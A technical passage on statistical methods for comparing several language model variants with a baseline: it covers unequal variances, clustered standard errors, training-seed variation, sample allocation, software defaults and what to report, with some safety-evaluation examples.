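The source of V5's excess variance also determines how much averaging over runs helps the correct test detect a difference from the baseline. With 50 items, the paired standard error of that difference is 4.2 points after one run. If the excess variance comes from sampling, twenty runs reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, and an observed improvement of 10 points would be very strong evidence of a real improvement. If it comes from interaction, the standard error is still 4.1 points after twenty runs, and only more items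 would help.

Two or three runs per item are enough to roughly tell these cases apart. The variance between runs of the same item, averaged over items, estimates a model's sampling variance. To estimate the interaction, the developer calculates the difference between the two models' mean scores on each item, takes the variance of those differences across items, and subtracts each model's sampling variance divided by its number of runs. When Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two runs of half their problems, the estimate differed from the value in the other half by about 0.1 on average.

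Studies appear to disagree on whether sampling a model's answers or choosing the questions usually adds more noise. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a model's score by 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent at most. Wang found that sampling usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over runs can greatly increase power. Much of the disagreement arises because Wang measured paired differences between models, which cancel out the question difficulty that the models share. In the running example, unlimited runs would lower the variance of a quiet model's own scores by only 10 percent, from 100 to 90, but would lower the variance of its difference from the baseline by 25 percent, from 80 to 60.

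Temperature also affects which source of noise is larger. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that sampling noise dominated at 0.8 and question noise at 0.2. These results come from tests of correctness, though. A variant that has learned to refuse a whole subject would have a large interaction with the items at any temperature.

### Item means and Miller's clustered standard error

The simplest fix is to average each model's runs on each item and use these item means in the paired or Welch-type test. This doesn't require knowing ρ, because the spread of the item means already reflects it.

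The alternative is to keep the individual responses and use a cluster-robust standard error. Current practice in language model evaluation largely follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who brought this method over from the social sciences. Let s̄ be the mean of all n scores and SE₀ the ordinary standard error. For score i in cluster c, the clustered standard error is

√[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)],

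where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores i and j in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel.

The formula is a sandwich estimate that sums the residuals within each cluster before squaring. Suppose a model fails one item in five and gives the same result in all five runs of each item. A failing item has five residuals of 0.8, which sum to 4, so it contributes 4² = 16. A passing item has five residuals of −0.2, which sum to −1, so it contributes 1. The average over items is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. Squaring the residuals before summing them would give an average of 0.8, so clustering multiplies the variance by 5, which is the factor 1 + 4ρ with ρ = 1.

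Miller used the formula mainly for related questions, such as several questions about one passage. For repeated runs, he recommended using each item's mean score across runs. When every item has the same number of runs, the two methods give the same standard error, apart from a small-sample factor.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error relative to ordinary | Implied correlation |
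|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 0.09 |

Miller reports the ratios for Anthropic models. The correlations are approximate because they are calculated from the inflation factor by assuming that all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

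Miller compares a variant with the baseline by applying the formula to the difference between their scores on each item. With several variants, the developer can do this for each one and then find the critical value as in the paired test, using correlations between the variants' cluster averages. This keeps V5's noise out of the other comparisons.

A mixed model doesn't automatically account for variants that differ in the correlation within items (ρ). Mandujano Reyes shows that its estimate agrees with Miller's if every cluster has the same internal correlation, and is otherwise a pooled approximation. A model with one variance for all items would therefore treat a variant with ρ = 0.2 and one with ρ = 0.8 alike. In an early version of his simulation, the software estimated both random effects at zero when clustering was weak, and so ignored the clusters.

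### Corrections for few clusters

Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, regardless of the number of clusters. That is adequate for DROP's 588 passages. With ten equal-sized clusters and normally distributed cluster means, the false-positive rate for a single comparison would be nearly 10 percent instead of 5. With Dunnett's large-sample value of 2.511 for five comparisons, the rate for each comparison would be about 4 percent instead of 1.2.

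The error comes partly from the standard error and partly from the critical value. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) describes cluster-robust variance estimators CR0 to CR3, which extend HC0 to HC3 to clusters. Miller's formula corresponds to CR0. For a mean over G equal clusters, CR1 and CR2 both multiply the CR0 variance by G/(G − 1), which makes it unbiased. CR3 resembles a jackknife that leaves out one cluster at a time, and overcorrects.

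The versions differ more when clusters vary in size. CR1 then still tends to be too small. CR2 is exactly unbiased if the errors follow a pattern the analyst specifies in advance, and it usually has little bias even if they don't. Pustejovsky and Tipton combine it with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. If each model answered every item the same number of times, an ordinary paired t test on the cluster means, with G − 1 degrees of freedom, is enough because it makes the same correction.

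*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) warns that, even with many clusters, tests can produce far too many false positives when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest, or when only a few clusters received the treatment. An evaluation could meet the first condition if one template generated half of its items. As a remedy, the paper offers a fast way to compute the jackknife version.

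Resampling whole clusters, as *evalci* does, has similar limits. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on mathematics problems generated from templates. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 97 percent of the time with 50 templates, but only 85 percent of the time with ten. On programming tasks, the figure was 53 percent with two code repositories and zero with one, since there was nothing to resample.

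The wild cluster bootstrap is an alternative that keeps every cluster and, for each one, randomly either flips the signs of all its residuals or leaves them unchanged. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied it to 22 clusters of tasks. The p-value rose ninefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion. The same increase would have raised a p-value of 0.01 to 0.09, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

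*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analysed 1,680 responses from a safety evaluation, 84 for each of 20 items. For harmful compliance, the p-value was 0.025 in the standard large-sample test and 0.18 when whole items were resampled. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because harmful responses were so rare that some resamples gave unstable standard errors, while 99.5 percent of resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. This objection to resampling is sound, but it doesn't make the large-sample test reliable with only 20 items, so the result is best treated as unsettled.

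Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, prefer a Bayesian model for small evaluations. In their simulations of clustered pass-or-fail scores, Miller's intervals were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. They did not test CR2 or a t distribution, so their results don't show that corrected clustered standard errors would fail. Their clustered model estimates one model's score, so a developer would have to extend it to compare several variants with a shared baseline.

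### Related items and shared judges

Clusters can be nested, for example when a developer turns each scenario into ten prompts and runs each prompt five times. Clustering on the scenario accounts for all correlation within it, including correlation between runs. The general rule in Anthropic's summary of Miller's work is to cluster on the unit that was drawn at random.

With Qiu's mathematics problems, the standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

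Qiu estimated ρ from other data, then widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the inflation factor. This brought coverage to 93–98 percent when problems came from 50 or fewer templates. On the programming tasks, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. But Qiu stresses that these are predictions for a typical system, and ρ ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 across systems. Using a typical ρ for an erratic variant would repeat the mistake of pooling, because it would replace that variant's own noise with an average.

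Clustering also affects some comparisons far more than others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the inflation factor for paired differences within nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, with its 14 subjects as clusters. The median was 1.88, but two pairs had factors of 6.7 and 31.5 because specific subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.036 is enough to produce a factor of 31.5.

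Whether a developer should apply such a factor depends on the claim. If the evaluation is meant to cover exactly those 14 subjects in fixed proportions, the subjects are not a random sample and differences between them are not noise. Qiu showed this with another mathematics benchmark. Clustering its questions by combination of subject and difficulty seemed to explain the extra variance between samples, but holding the proportions of those combinations fixed removed the problem, and ordinary intervals then had 99 percent coverage.

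Repeated ratings by one judge model are correlated too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a judge's ratings of the same item on one benchmark, so ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repeating the ratings reduces the judge's random error but not its consistent mistakes.

When one judge scores every response, that judge is a single cluster, so clustered standard errors cannot show how much the results depend on it. Measuring that dependence requires a second judge or a set of human labels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar concern, that a judge that repeats an error on near-identical responses makes two models look more alike than they are. Two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models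 without seeing the judge's labels. The effect under study, a difference between two correlations, was 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with the human labels. The judge had not created the effect, but the size of the effect remained uncertain because the interval from the human labels ran from 0.036 to 0.294.

### Training seeds as the unit

When a claim is about a training recipe, all the scores from one trained model form a cluster. The simplest analysis averages each model's scores and compares the averages between recipes.

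Seeds need this treatment because they can shift a model's behaviour on many items at once. Wang points out that sampling noise is independent across questions but the effect of a training seed is not, so adding questions doesn't average out the seed effect. Wang also compared models that differed only in their seed, using questions as the unit of analysis. Significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance on one benchmark and less often on another.

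The seed effect can be large. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five seeds of one recipe gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar studies usually report.

A developer must also decide which parts of training to repeat. Chang and colleagues applied the same safety training to 75 base models built from 25 sets of pretraining data, using two seeds for each model. The pretraining data accounted for 49 percent of the variance in jailbreak success rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent, all with wide margins of error. Repeating only the safety training would therefore miss most of the variation among models with the same data. A developer can accept that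 when claiming that a recipe improves this particular baseline, but not when claiming that it improves models of this kind.

Using the same seed numbers for every recipe does not necessarily create matched pairs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on different hardware. The prompts that broke the three models matched each other barely more closely than prompts that broke models trained with different seeds. Treating the runs as independent groups is safer unless the developer has evidence that equal seeds produce similar models.

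When all trained models answer the same items, the spread between seeds does not include the uncertainty from the choice of items. If a recipe does unusually well on certain items with every seed, its models will have similar scores, but their advantage will still depend on those items. To generalize to new seeds and new items, one can use a cautious standard error that combines both sources, √(SE²seeds + SE²items). The first term is calculated across trained models, and the second across items after averaging each item's scores over seeds. With standard errors of 2.0 points from seeds and 1.3 from items, the combined standard error is 2.4 points. This is slightly too large because both terms include the remaining noise in individual scores.

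### Pooling with three to five seeds

The argument for pooling the variance is strongest when each recipe has only a few seeds. The table gives Bonferroni critical values for comparing five variants with a baseline when all six have the same number of training runs.

| Seeds per recipe | Pooled | Separate, equally noisy groups | Separate, one group much noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.05 (12 degrees of freedom) | 4.60 (4) | 9.92 (2) |
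| 5 | 2.80 (24) | 3.36 (8) | 4.60 (4) |
| 10 | 2.67 (54) | 2.88 (18) | 3.25 (9) |

With three seeds and equal variances, a real difference of four standard errors would be significant about 80 percent of the time in the pooled test and 45 percent of the time with separate variances. Variance estimates from three models are also very imprecise. In one case out of 20, the sample standard deviation is less than 0.16 times or more than 1.92 times the true one, so a recipe can look stable only because its three models happened to score alike.

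A preliminary test for unequal variances cannot reliably show whether the variances differ when each group has only a few seeds. With three seeds in each of two groups, one sample standard deviation would have to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

But small samples do not make pooling less biased. If one of the five variants has three times the standard deviation of the other groups, its false-positive rate in the pooled test with three seeds is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Unequal variances are also to be expected, since some training recipes work with every seed and others fail on some. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to experiments in reinforcement learning, notes that different algorithms rarely have equal variances and recommends Welch's test.

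When variances are unequal, pooling them distorts comparisons in Dunnett's test because the pooled estimate includes groups outside each comparison. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that unequal standard deviations hardly changed the false-positive rates when scores were normally distributed, but it simulated comparisons of only two algorithms, so that result doesn't carry over to Dunnett's test.

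Clustered standard errors on the individual responses do not make up for having too few seeds. A variant with three trained models has only three clusters, and econometricians warn that these standard errors can be unreliable with so few treated clusters. With equal noise and the large-sample critical value for five comparisons, CR0 would have a false-positive rate of about 11 percent per comparison and CR3 about 4 percent.

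Between pooling and separation lies shrinkage, which moves each group's variance part of the way towards a common value. Geneticists use it when they measure thousands of genes in a handful of samples. In the version that Gordon Smyth published in 2004, the new estimate is

(d₀s₀² + d s²) / (d₀ + d),

where s² is the group's own variance with d degrees of freedom, s₀² is the common value, and d₀ sets how strongly the estimate leans on it. With d₀ = 0 the variances stay separate, and as d₀ grows they approach full pooling. If the true variances do scatter around s₀² as the method assumes, each estimate has d₀ + d degrees of freedom.

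Suppose each recipe has three seeds, the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points for the quiet groups and 6 for V5, and the sample variances equal the true ones. The variances are then 4 and 36, and the average across all groups is 9.3. Shrinking each variance toward that average with d₀ = 4 gives 7.6 for the quiet groups and 18.2 for V5.

| Method | Quiet comparison: standard error | V5: standard error |
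|---|---|---|
| Separate variances | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shrinkage towards the average | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Full pooling | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shrinking the variances towards their average removes only about a third of the distortion here, because the average includes V5's high variance. Shrinking towards the median variance, 4, would leave the low-variance groups unaffected, but V5's standard error would fall to 2.5 points, as low as in the pooled test. Shrinkage works best when variances differ moderately, and it helps little when a single group's variance is extreme.

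Choosing d₀ is also harder than in genetics, because six recipes are too few to estimate how much true variances differ from one another, whereas thousands of genes are enough. A developer who has retrained similar recipes before can set both s₀² and d₀ from those earlier runs, before seeing the new scores. Without earlier runs, separate variances are safer for any recipe that might be unstable, even though a test with three seeds will then detect only very large differences.

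## Planning, running and reporting the comparison

The developer first has to decide how many items or training runs each group gets, because no test can make up for too few scores in the group where they matter most.

### Dunnett's rule for the baseline

The baseline is in all k comparisons and each variant is in only one, so an extra baseline score improves the comparisons more than an extra variant score does. Suppose every model answers its own items, all groups are equally noisy, the baseline has n₀ scores and each variant has n. The variance of a difference is then proportional to 1/n + 1/n₀. Taking one score from each variant raises this sum by about 1/n², and giving those k scores to the baseline lowers it by about k/n₀². The two changes balance when n₀ = √k × n, which is why Dunnett recommended about √k times as many observations for the baseline as for each variant.

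With five variants, √k is 2.24. If the developer can collect 300 scores, the rule assigns about 90 to the baseline and 42 to each variant. In the running example with equal noise, this lowers the standard error from 2.00 points with equal groups to 1.87. Equal groups would need about 344 scores to match that.

The best ratio is slightly below √k, because a larger baseline group makes the comparisons less correlated, which raises the critical value a little. *Tables of Optimal Allocations of Observations for Comparing Treatments with a Control* (Bechhofer and Tamhane, 1981) implies a ratio of 2.11 for five two-sided comparisons at the 95 percent level.

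Dunnett's calculation also assumes a pooled variance, whose degrees of freedom depend only on the total number of scores. With separate variances and few training seeds, following the rule can make differences harder to detect. Suppose a developer has a budget of 30 training runs. With five runs per recipe, each comparison has 8 degrees of freedom, and a difference must reach about 2.0 standard deviations to be significant. With ten runs for the baseline and four for each of the five variants, the standard error is smaller, but each comparison has only 5.6 degrees of freedom, so the difference must reach about 2.1 standard deviations.

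### Dividing scores when one variant is noisy

Dunnett's rule takes account of how many comparisons a group enters but not of how noisy the group is. Chandereng, Wei and Chappell (2018), in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials*, derived a version for unequal variances. It minimises the sum of the variances of all k differences,

kσ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁ + … + σₖ²/nₖ,

for a fixed total number of scores. The solution gives the baseline a share proportional to σ₀√k and each variant a share proportional to its own σᵢ.

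In the running example with a noisy V5, the shares are 10√5 = 22.4 for the baseline, 10 for each of the four quiet variants and 30 for V5, which add up to 92.4. The baseline should get about 74 of 300 scores, each quiet variant 32 and V5 98.

The table compares this plan with three others. Power is the approximate chance that the plug-in procedure detects a true difference of 7 points for V1 or 10 points for V5.

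| Plan | Baseline / each quiet variant / V5 | Standard error, quiet variants | Standard error, V5 | Power, V1 | Power, V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 50 / 50 / 50 | 2.00 | 4.47 | 82% | 36% |
| Dunnett's rule | 90 / 42 / 42 | 1.87 | 4.75 | 87% | 30% |
| By standard deviation | 74 / 32 / 98 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 75% | 69% |
| Equal precision | 65 / 18 / 163 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 47% | 88% |

Dunnett's rule makes V5's comparison even less precise than equal groups do, because it gives fewer scores to V5, the noisiest variant. Allocating scores in proportion to standard deviation nearly doubles the power for V5 and lowers V1's power by seven percentage points. The last plan follows Bechhofer and Tamhane, who wanted intervals of the same width for every comparison. It allocates scores to the variants in proportion to their variances, so V5 gets nine times as many as a low-variance variant,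 and V1's power falls below one half.

The best plan therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) describes the same choice for factorial experiments, where one standard criterion makes group sizes proportional to standard deviations, another makes them proportional to variances, and a third makes them equal. In the paper's example, optimal allocation saved only a modest number of observations. If V5 is an exploratory recipe that nobody expects to ship, equal groups or Dunnett's rule would be reasonable.

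Giving the noisiest variant the fewest scores is the one plan to avoid. This can happen by accident, for example if an erratic variant often times out or its developer stops the run early. Suppose V5 has 20 scores and the other five groups have 56 each. The correct standard error for V5 is then 6.8 points, with about 20 degrees of freedom, so even a difference of 19 points would barely be significant. The pooled test is worse because it underestimates V5's standard error as 3.2 points, which gives it a false-positive rate of about 24 percent for V5.

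Cost can also justify unequal group sizes. *You can learn a lot from a simple simulation* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls an expensive treatment the simplest reason for them. If one model's scores cost c times as much as the others', the best plan divides its share by √c, so a variant that costs four times as much to run should get half the scores it otherwise would.

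### Where the standard deviations come from

The developer has to plan with estimates from a pilot run or from earlier evaluations of similar recipes. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviations follow from the expected failure rates. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (2025) points out that when two groups are compared on such scores, equal group sizes are best only if the two rates are equal or add up to 100 percent.

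Following this advice literally can do harm when failures are rare. If the baseline fails on 40 percent of items and the developer expects all five variants to fail on 2 percent, the formula gives the baseline nearly eight times as many items as each variant. With 300 items in total, each variant would get only 23. A variant with a true failure rate of 2 percent would pass all 23 items 63 percent of the time, and Welch-type and sandwich tests are unreliable when that happens. Here, giving every group a minimum number of items is more important than using the optimal ratio.

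When all models answer the same items, the developer can give V5 more runs per item, but giving it more items than the others would lose the benefit of pairing. The same calculation then applies to the sampling noise alone. In the earlier case where V5's sampling variance was 800 and a quiet model's was 10, V5 should get about nine times as many runs as a quiet variant, and the baseline about twice as many as a quiet variant.

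### Why a preliminary test of the variances is a poor guide

A preliminary test for unequal variances often misses a real difference in small samples, where the choice of whether to pool the variances matters most. Many textbooks still suggest pooling them if such a test finds no significant difference. Suppose each of six groups has five scores and one variant has twice the standard deviation of the other groups. Even if the developer knew in advance which variant to suspect, a one-sided F test comparing it with the other five groups would miss the difference 41 percent of the time.

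The preliminary test misses the unequal variances when the noisy variant's sample variance is low by chance, which makes the pooled variance even lower than usual. In these cases, the pooled test therefore produces false positives for that variant more often than it would if the developer always pooled.

*Simultaneous comparisons of treatments versus control (Dunnett-type tests) for location-scale alternatives* (Hothorn, 2021) reanalyses a toxicology study that shows how little guidance the preliminary test gives. The study measured cholesterol in a control group and five dose groups of ten animals each. The lowest dose group had a standard deviation of 11.4, compared with 5.5 to 7.5 in the other groups. Levene's test, a common test of equal variances, gave p = 0.07, so a researcher using the 5 percent level would pool the variances and one using the 10 percent level would not.

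With large groups, using separate variances reduces power very little. The developer should therefore choose separate variances in advance, unless there are very few seeds and good earlier evidence that the recipes are equally noisy. Choosing in advance also keeps the developer from picking the more flattering analysis after seeing both. In the running example, that would be the pooled analysis, which makes V5's improvement significant and V1's harm not significant. The developer should record the test, the list of variants, the unit of observation and the rule for missing scores in a dated plan.

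### What common software assumes

Functions with similar names make different assumptions, so "we used Dunnett's test" does not tell a reader which variance entered the standard errors.

| Software | Variance by default | Other options | Same items for all models | Repeated runs or related items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy, dunnett | pooled | none | no | no |
| multcomp, glht | pooled, for an ordinary linear model | sandwich | through a mixed model | through a mixed model or a covariance matrix from the user |
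| SimComp, SimTestDiff | separate | pooled | no | no |
| PMCMRplus, dunnettTest | pooled | none | no | no |
| PMCMRplus, tamhaneDunnettTest | separate, with simplified degrees of freedom | none | no | no |
| evalci | separate for each pair, from item differences | unpaired tests | yes | cluster bootstrap for intervals |

SciPy implements Dunnett's original test and has no argument for unequal variances. Python users who need to allow for unequal variances can instead run separate Welch or paired tests with Holm's correction.

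In R, the multcomp package takes the variance from the fitted model. Its August 2026 manual, *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models* by Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2026), shows how to use a sandwich variance instead by adding the argument `vcov. = vcovHC`. For mixed models, the package uses a normal distribution unless the user supplies degrees of freedom. With only ten or fifteen scenarios, the normal distribution makes the test too lenient.

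SimComp, documented by Hasler and Kluss (2019) in *Simultaneous Comparisons for Multiple Endpoints*, is the most direct choice for separate groups of items. According to the page *Simultaneous Tests for General Contrasts (Differences) of Means of Multiple Endpoints*, its test function runs the plug-in procedure when there is one outcome and the variances may differ. Users get this version unless they set covar.equal = TRUE.

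PMCMRplus, another R package, has a version of Dunnett's test for unequal variances, but it can use far too many degrees of freedom. *Dunnett's Many-to-One Comparisons Test* documents the package's pooled version, and CRAN's *Calculate Pairwise Multiple Comparisons of Mean Rank Sums Extended* (2024) lists the unequal-variance version, the Tamhane-Dunnett test. PMCMRplus' *Tamhane-Dunnett Many-to-One Comparison Test* gives that test's degrees of freedom as n₀ + nᵢ − 2, however noisy either group is, and the source code in Pohlert (2017), *Tamhane-Dunnett Many-to-One Comparison Test*, uses the same formula. For a baseline of 13 scores and a very noisy variant with four, the function uses 15 degrees of freedom, whereas the Welch-Satterthwaite formula gave about 3.2 in Hasler's simulated dataset with groups of that size. The function also sets the correlations to zero, but this makes the test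 only slightly stricter and can't compensate for so large an error.

*evalci* has no Dunnett test, but its paired tests suit models scored on the same items. Its function for comparing several models corrects for all pairs, so the developer should instead test each variant against the baseline separately and apply Holm's correction to only those k comparisons. The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which controls the expected share of false positives among the significant results, a weaker guarantee than controlling the familywise error rate.

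If a function can't handle repeated runs, the developer should average them before calling it. SciPy and multcomp use random numbers to compute critical probabilities, so a p-value very close to 0.05 can change between calls unless the user fixes the random seed.

### Checking a published table

A reader can often detect harmful pooling from the group means, standard deviations and sizes alone. If a table gives standard errors of the group means instead, each standard deviation is the standard error times √n, where n is the group size. For pass-or-fail scores, it is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the pass rate. If groups of equal size have very different standard deviations but the intervals for their differences from the baseline are all equally wide, the analysis pooled the variance.

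The cholesterol study makes a good exercise. These figures come from the raw data that Hothorn printed.

| Dose | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 95.1 | 7.3 |
| 62.5 | 111.1 | 11.4 |
| 125 | 94.0 | 5.5 |
| 250 | 86.6 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 83.4 | 7.5 |
| 1000 | 78.8 | 7.5 |

Dose 250 and the control both have low variance, and the mean for dose 250 is 8.5 points lower. With the variance pooled over all six groups, the standard error of the difference is 3.53, so t = −2.41. Its absolute value is below the critical value of 2.59, so the difference is not significant.

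The first check is to recompute this comparison using only the variances of its two groups. The standard error is then √(7.3²/10 + 7.0²/10), or about 3.18, and t is −2.67. The noisy group had therefore inflated the standard error by 11 percent. But the comparison now has only 18 degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 2.76, so the difference is still not significant.

The second check leaves the noisy group out of the pooled variance but keeps the critical value for five comparisons. The standard error falls to 3.12 and t becomes −2.72, which exceeds in absolute value the critical value of 2.61 at 45 degrees of freedom. The conclusion about dose 250 therefore depends on whether the calculation includes the noise at a different dose. Since the two checks lead to different conclusions, the result is best described as borderline. In the running example they lead to the same conclusion,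 because V1's t changes from −2.29 to −3.50 in both, far beyond any of the critical values.

Hasler and Kluss's function ermvnorm generates artificial data with exactly the published means and standard deviations. Running the plug-in procedure on these data gives the same t statistics as the real scores would, because the statistics depend only on the means, standard deviations and group sizes. The multcomp function parm accepts published estimates and their variances directly.

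If all models answered the same items, the correct standard error depends on the item-level differences, so group standard deviations aren't enough to calculate it. The unpaired calculation still gives a cautious bound if item difficulty affects the models similarly. *evalci* used this reasoning to reanalyse nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, and *evalci* notes that a paired analysis could only have lowered that number.

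A developer can leave out the noisy variant to check the conclusions, but should not make this the main analysis after seeing the scores. Dropping a variant only when this makes another result significant creates extra chances of a false positive. Omitting the variant entirely also lowers the critical value, as if nobody had tested it, and hides the recipe's erratic results. Estimating a separate variance for each model protects the other comparisons just as well and keeps all the results in the table.

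### When the noise is itself a safety finding

In a safety evaluation, a variant's higher variance may be the most important result, because a variant can have an acceptable mean and still be dangerous. The variant in the earlier graded example averaged 75 points out of 100, but 6 percent of its answers were catastrophic. Over 10,000 similar prompts, it would give about 600 such answers, while a steady variant with the same mean might give none.

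Hothorn proposed testing for changes in mean and spread together. The method replaces every score with its distance from its group's median, which is called the Levene transformation. An erratic group has larger distances on average, so a Dunnett-type test on the transformed scores compares each variant's spread with the baseline's. The combined test adds the usual comparisons of means, for 2k comparisons in total, and takes one critical value from their joint distribution. In the running example, V5's average distance from its median would be about 24 points, compared with 8 for the baseline. With separate variances, the t statistic for that difference is about 5.9, so V5 is clearly more erratic than the baseline even though the evidence about its mean is weak.

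Hothorn simulated three treatment groups and a control. A noisy group had three times the standard deviation of the quiet ones. The table shows how often each test gave at least one significant difference of the kind it tests for.

| Situation | Means, pooled variance | Means, sandwich variance | Spread only | Means and spread combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group has a higher mean | 96% | 94% | 4% | 93% |
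| One group is noisy | 10% | 5% | 73% | 66% |
| One group has a higher mean and is noisy | 52% | 31% | 72% | 82% |
| One group has a higher mean, another is noisy | 54% | 93% | 72% | 81% |

The combined test loses little when only one kind of change is present, and does best when a variant changes in both ways. Its weakness shows in the last row, where its comparison of means found a significant difference only 41 percent of the time because it still pooled the variance. Most of the 81 percent came from detecting the noisy group. A developer with one noisy variant should use a sandwich variance in the combined test, as Hothorn and colleagues' manual shows how to do.

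Testing both kinds of change raises the threshold for each. In a plant experiment that Hothorn reanalysed, the p-value for a difference in spread between one genetic line and the wild type rose from 0.03 when he tested spread alone to 0.07 in the combined test. A developer who cares about both kinds of change should plan for the combined test from the start.

A test of spread adds no information when each safety item gets one pass-or-fail answer, because the failure rate then determines the variance. Graded scores, or failure rates over several runs of each item, avoid this problem. A test of spread also has little power to detect rare catastrophic answers. For the variant with three such answers in 50, the transformed scores would give a t of only about 1.6, and Fisher's exact test comparing those three with none in the baseline gives p = 0.24. The developer should therefore also count the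 severe failures, read them, and run more items of the kind that produced them.

### What to report

With the following information, a reader can repeat the checks above and judge how far the result extends:

- the claim the comparison is meant to support, and what counts as one observation for it
- every variant tested, including abandoned ones, and the number of items, runs per item and training seeds for each model
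- each group's mean and standard deviation, and for shared items the standard deviation of each variant's item-level differences from the baseline
- the test, the type of variance estimate, the degrees of freedom and the correction for multiple comparisons, with the software version, function and any changed settings
- the difference from the baseline for every variant, with its adjusted interval and p-value, whether significant or not
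- when the developer chose the analysis, and any later change to it
- missing scores for each model, and how the analysis treated them
- the number of severe failures and the lowest scores for each model
- the item-level scores themselves, if publishing them would not expose the evaluation or harmful content
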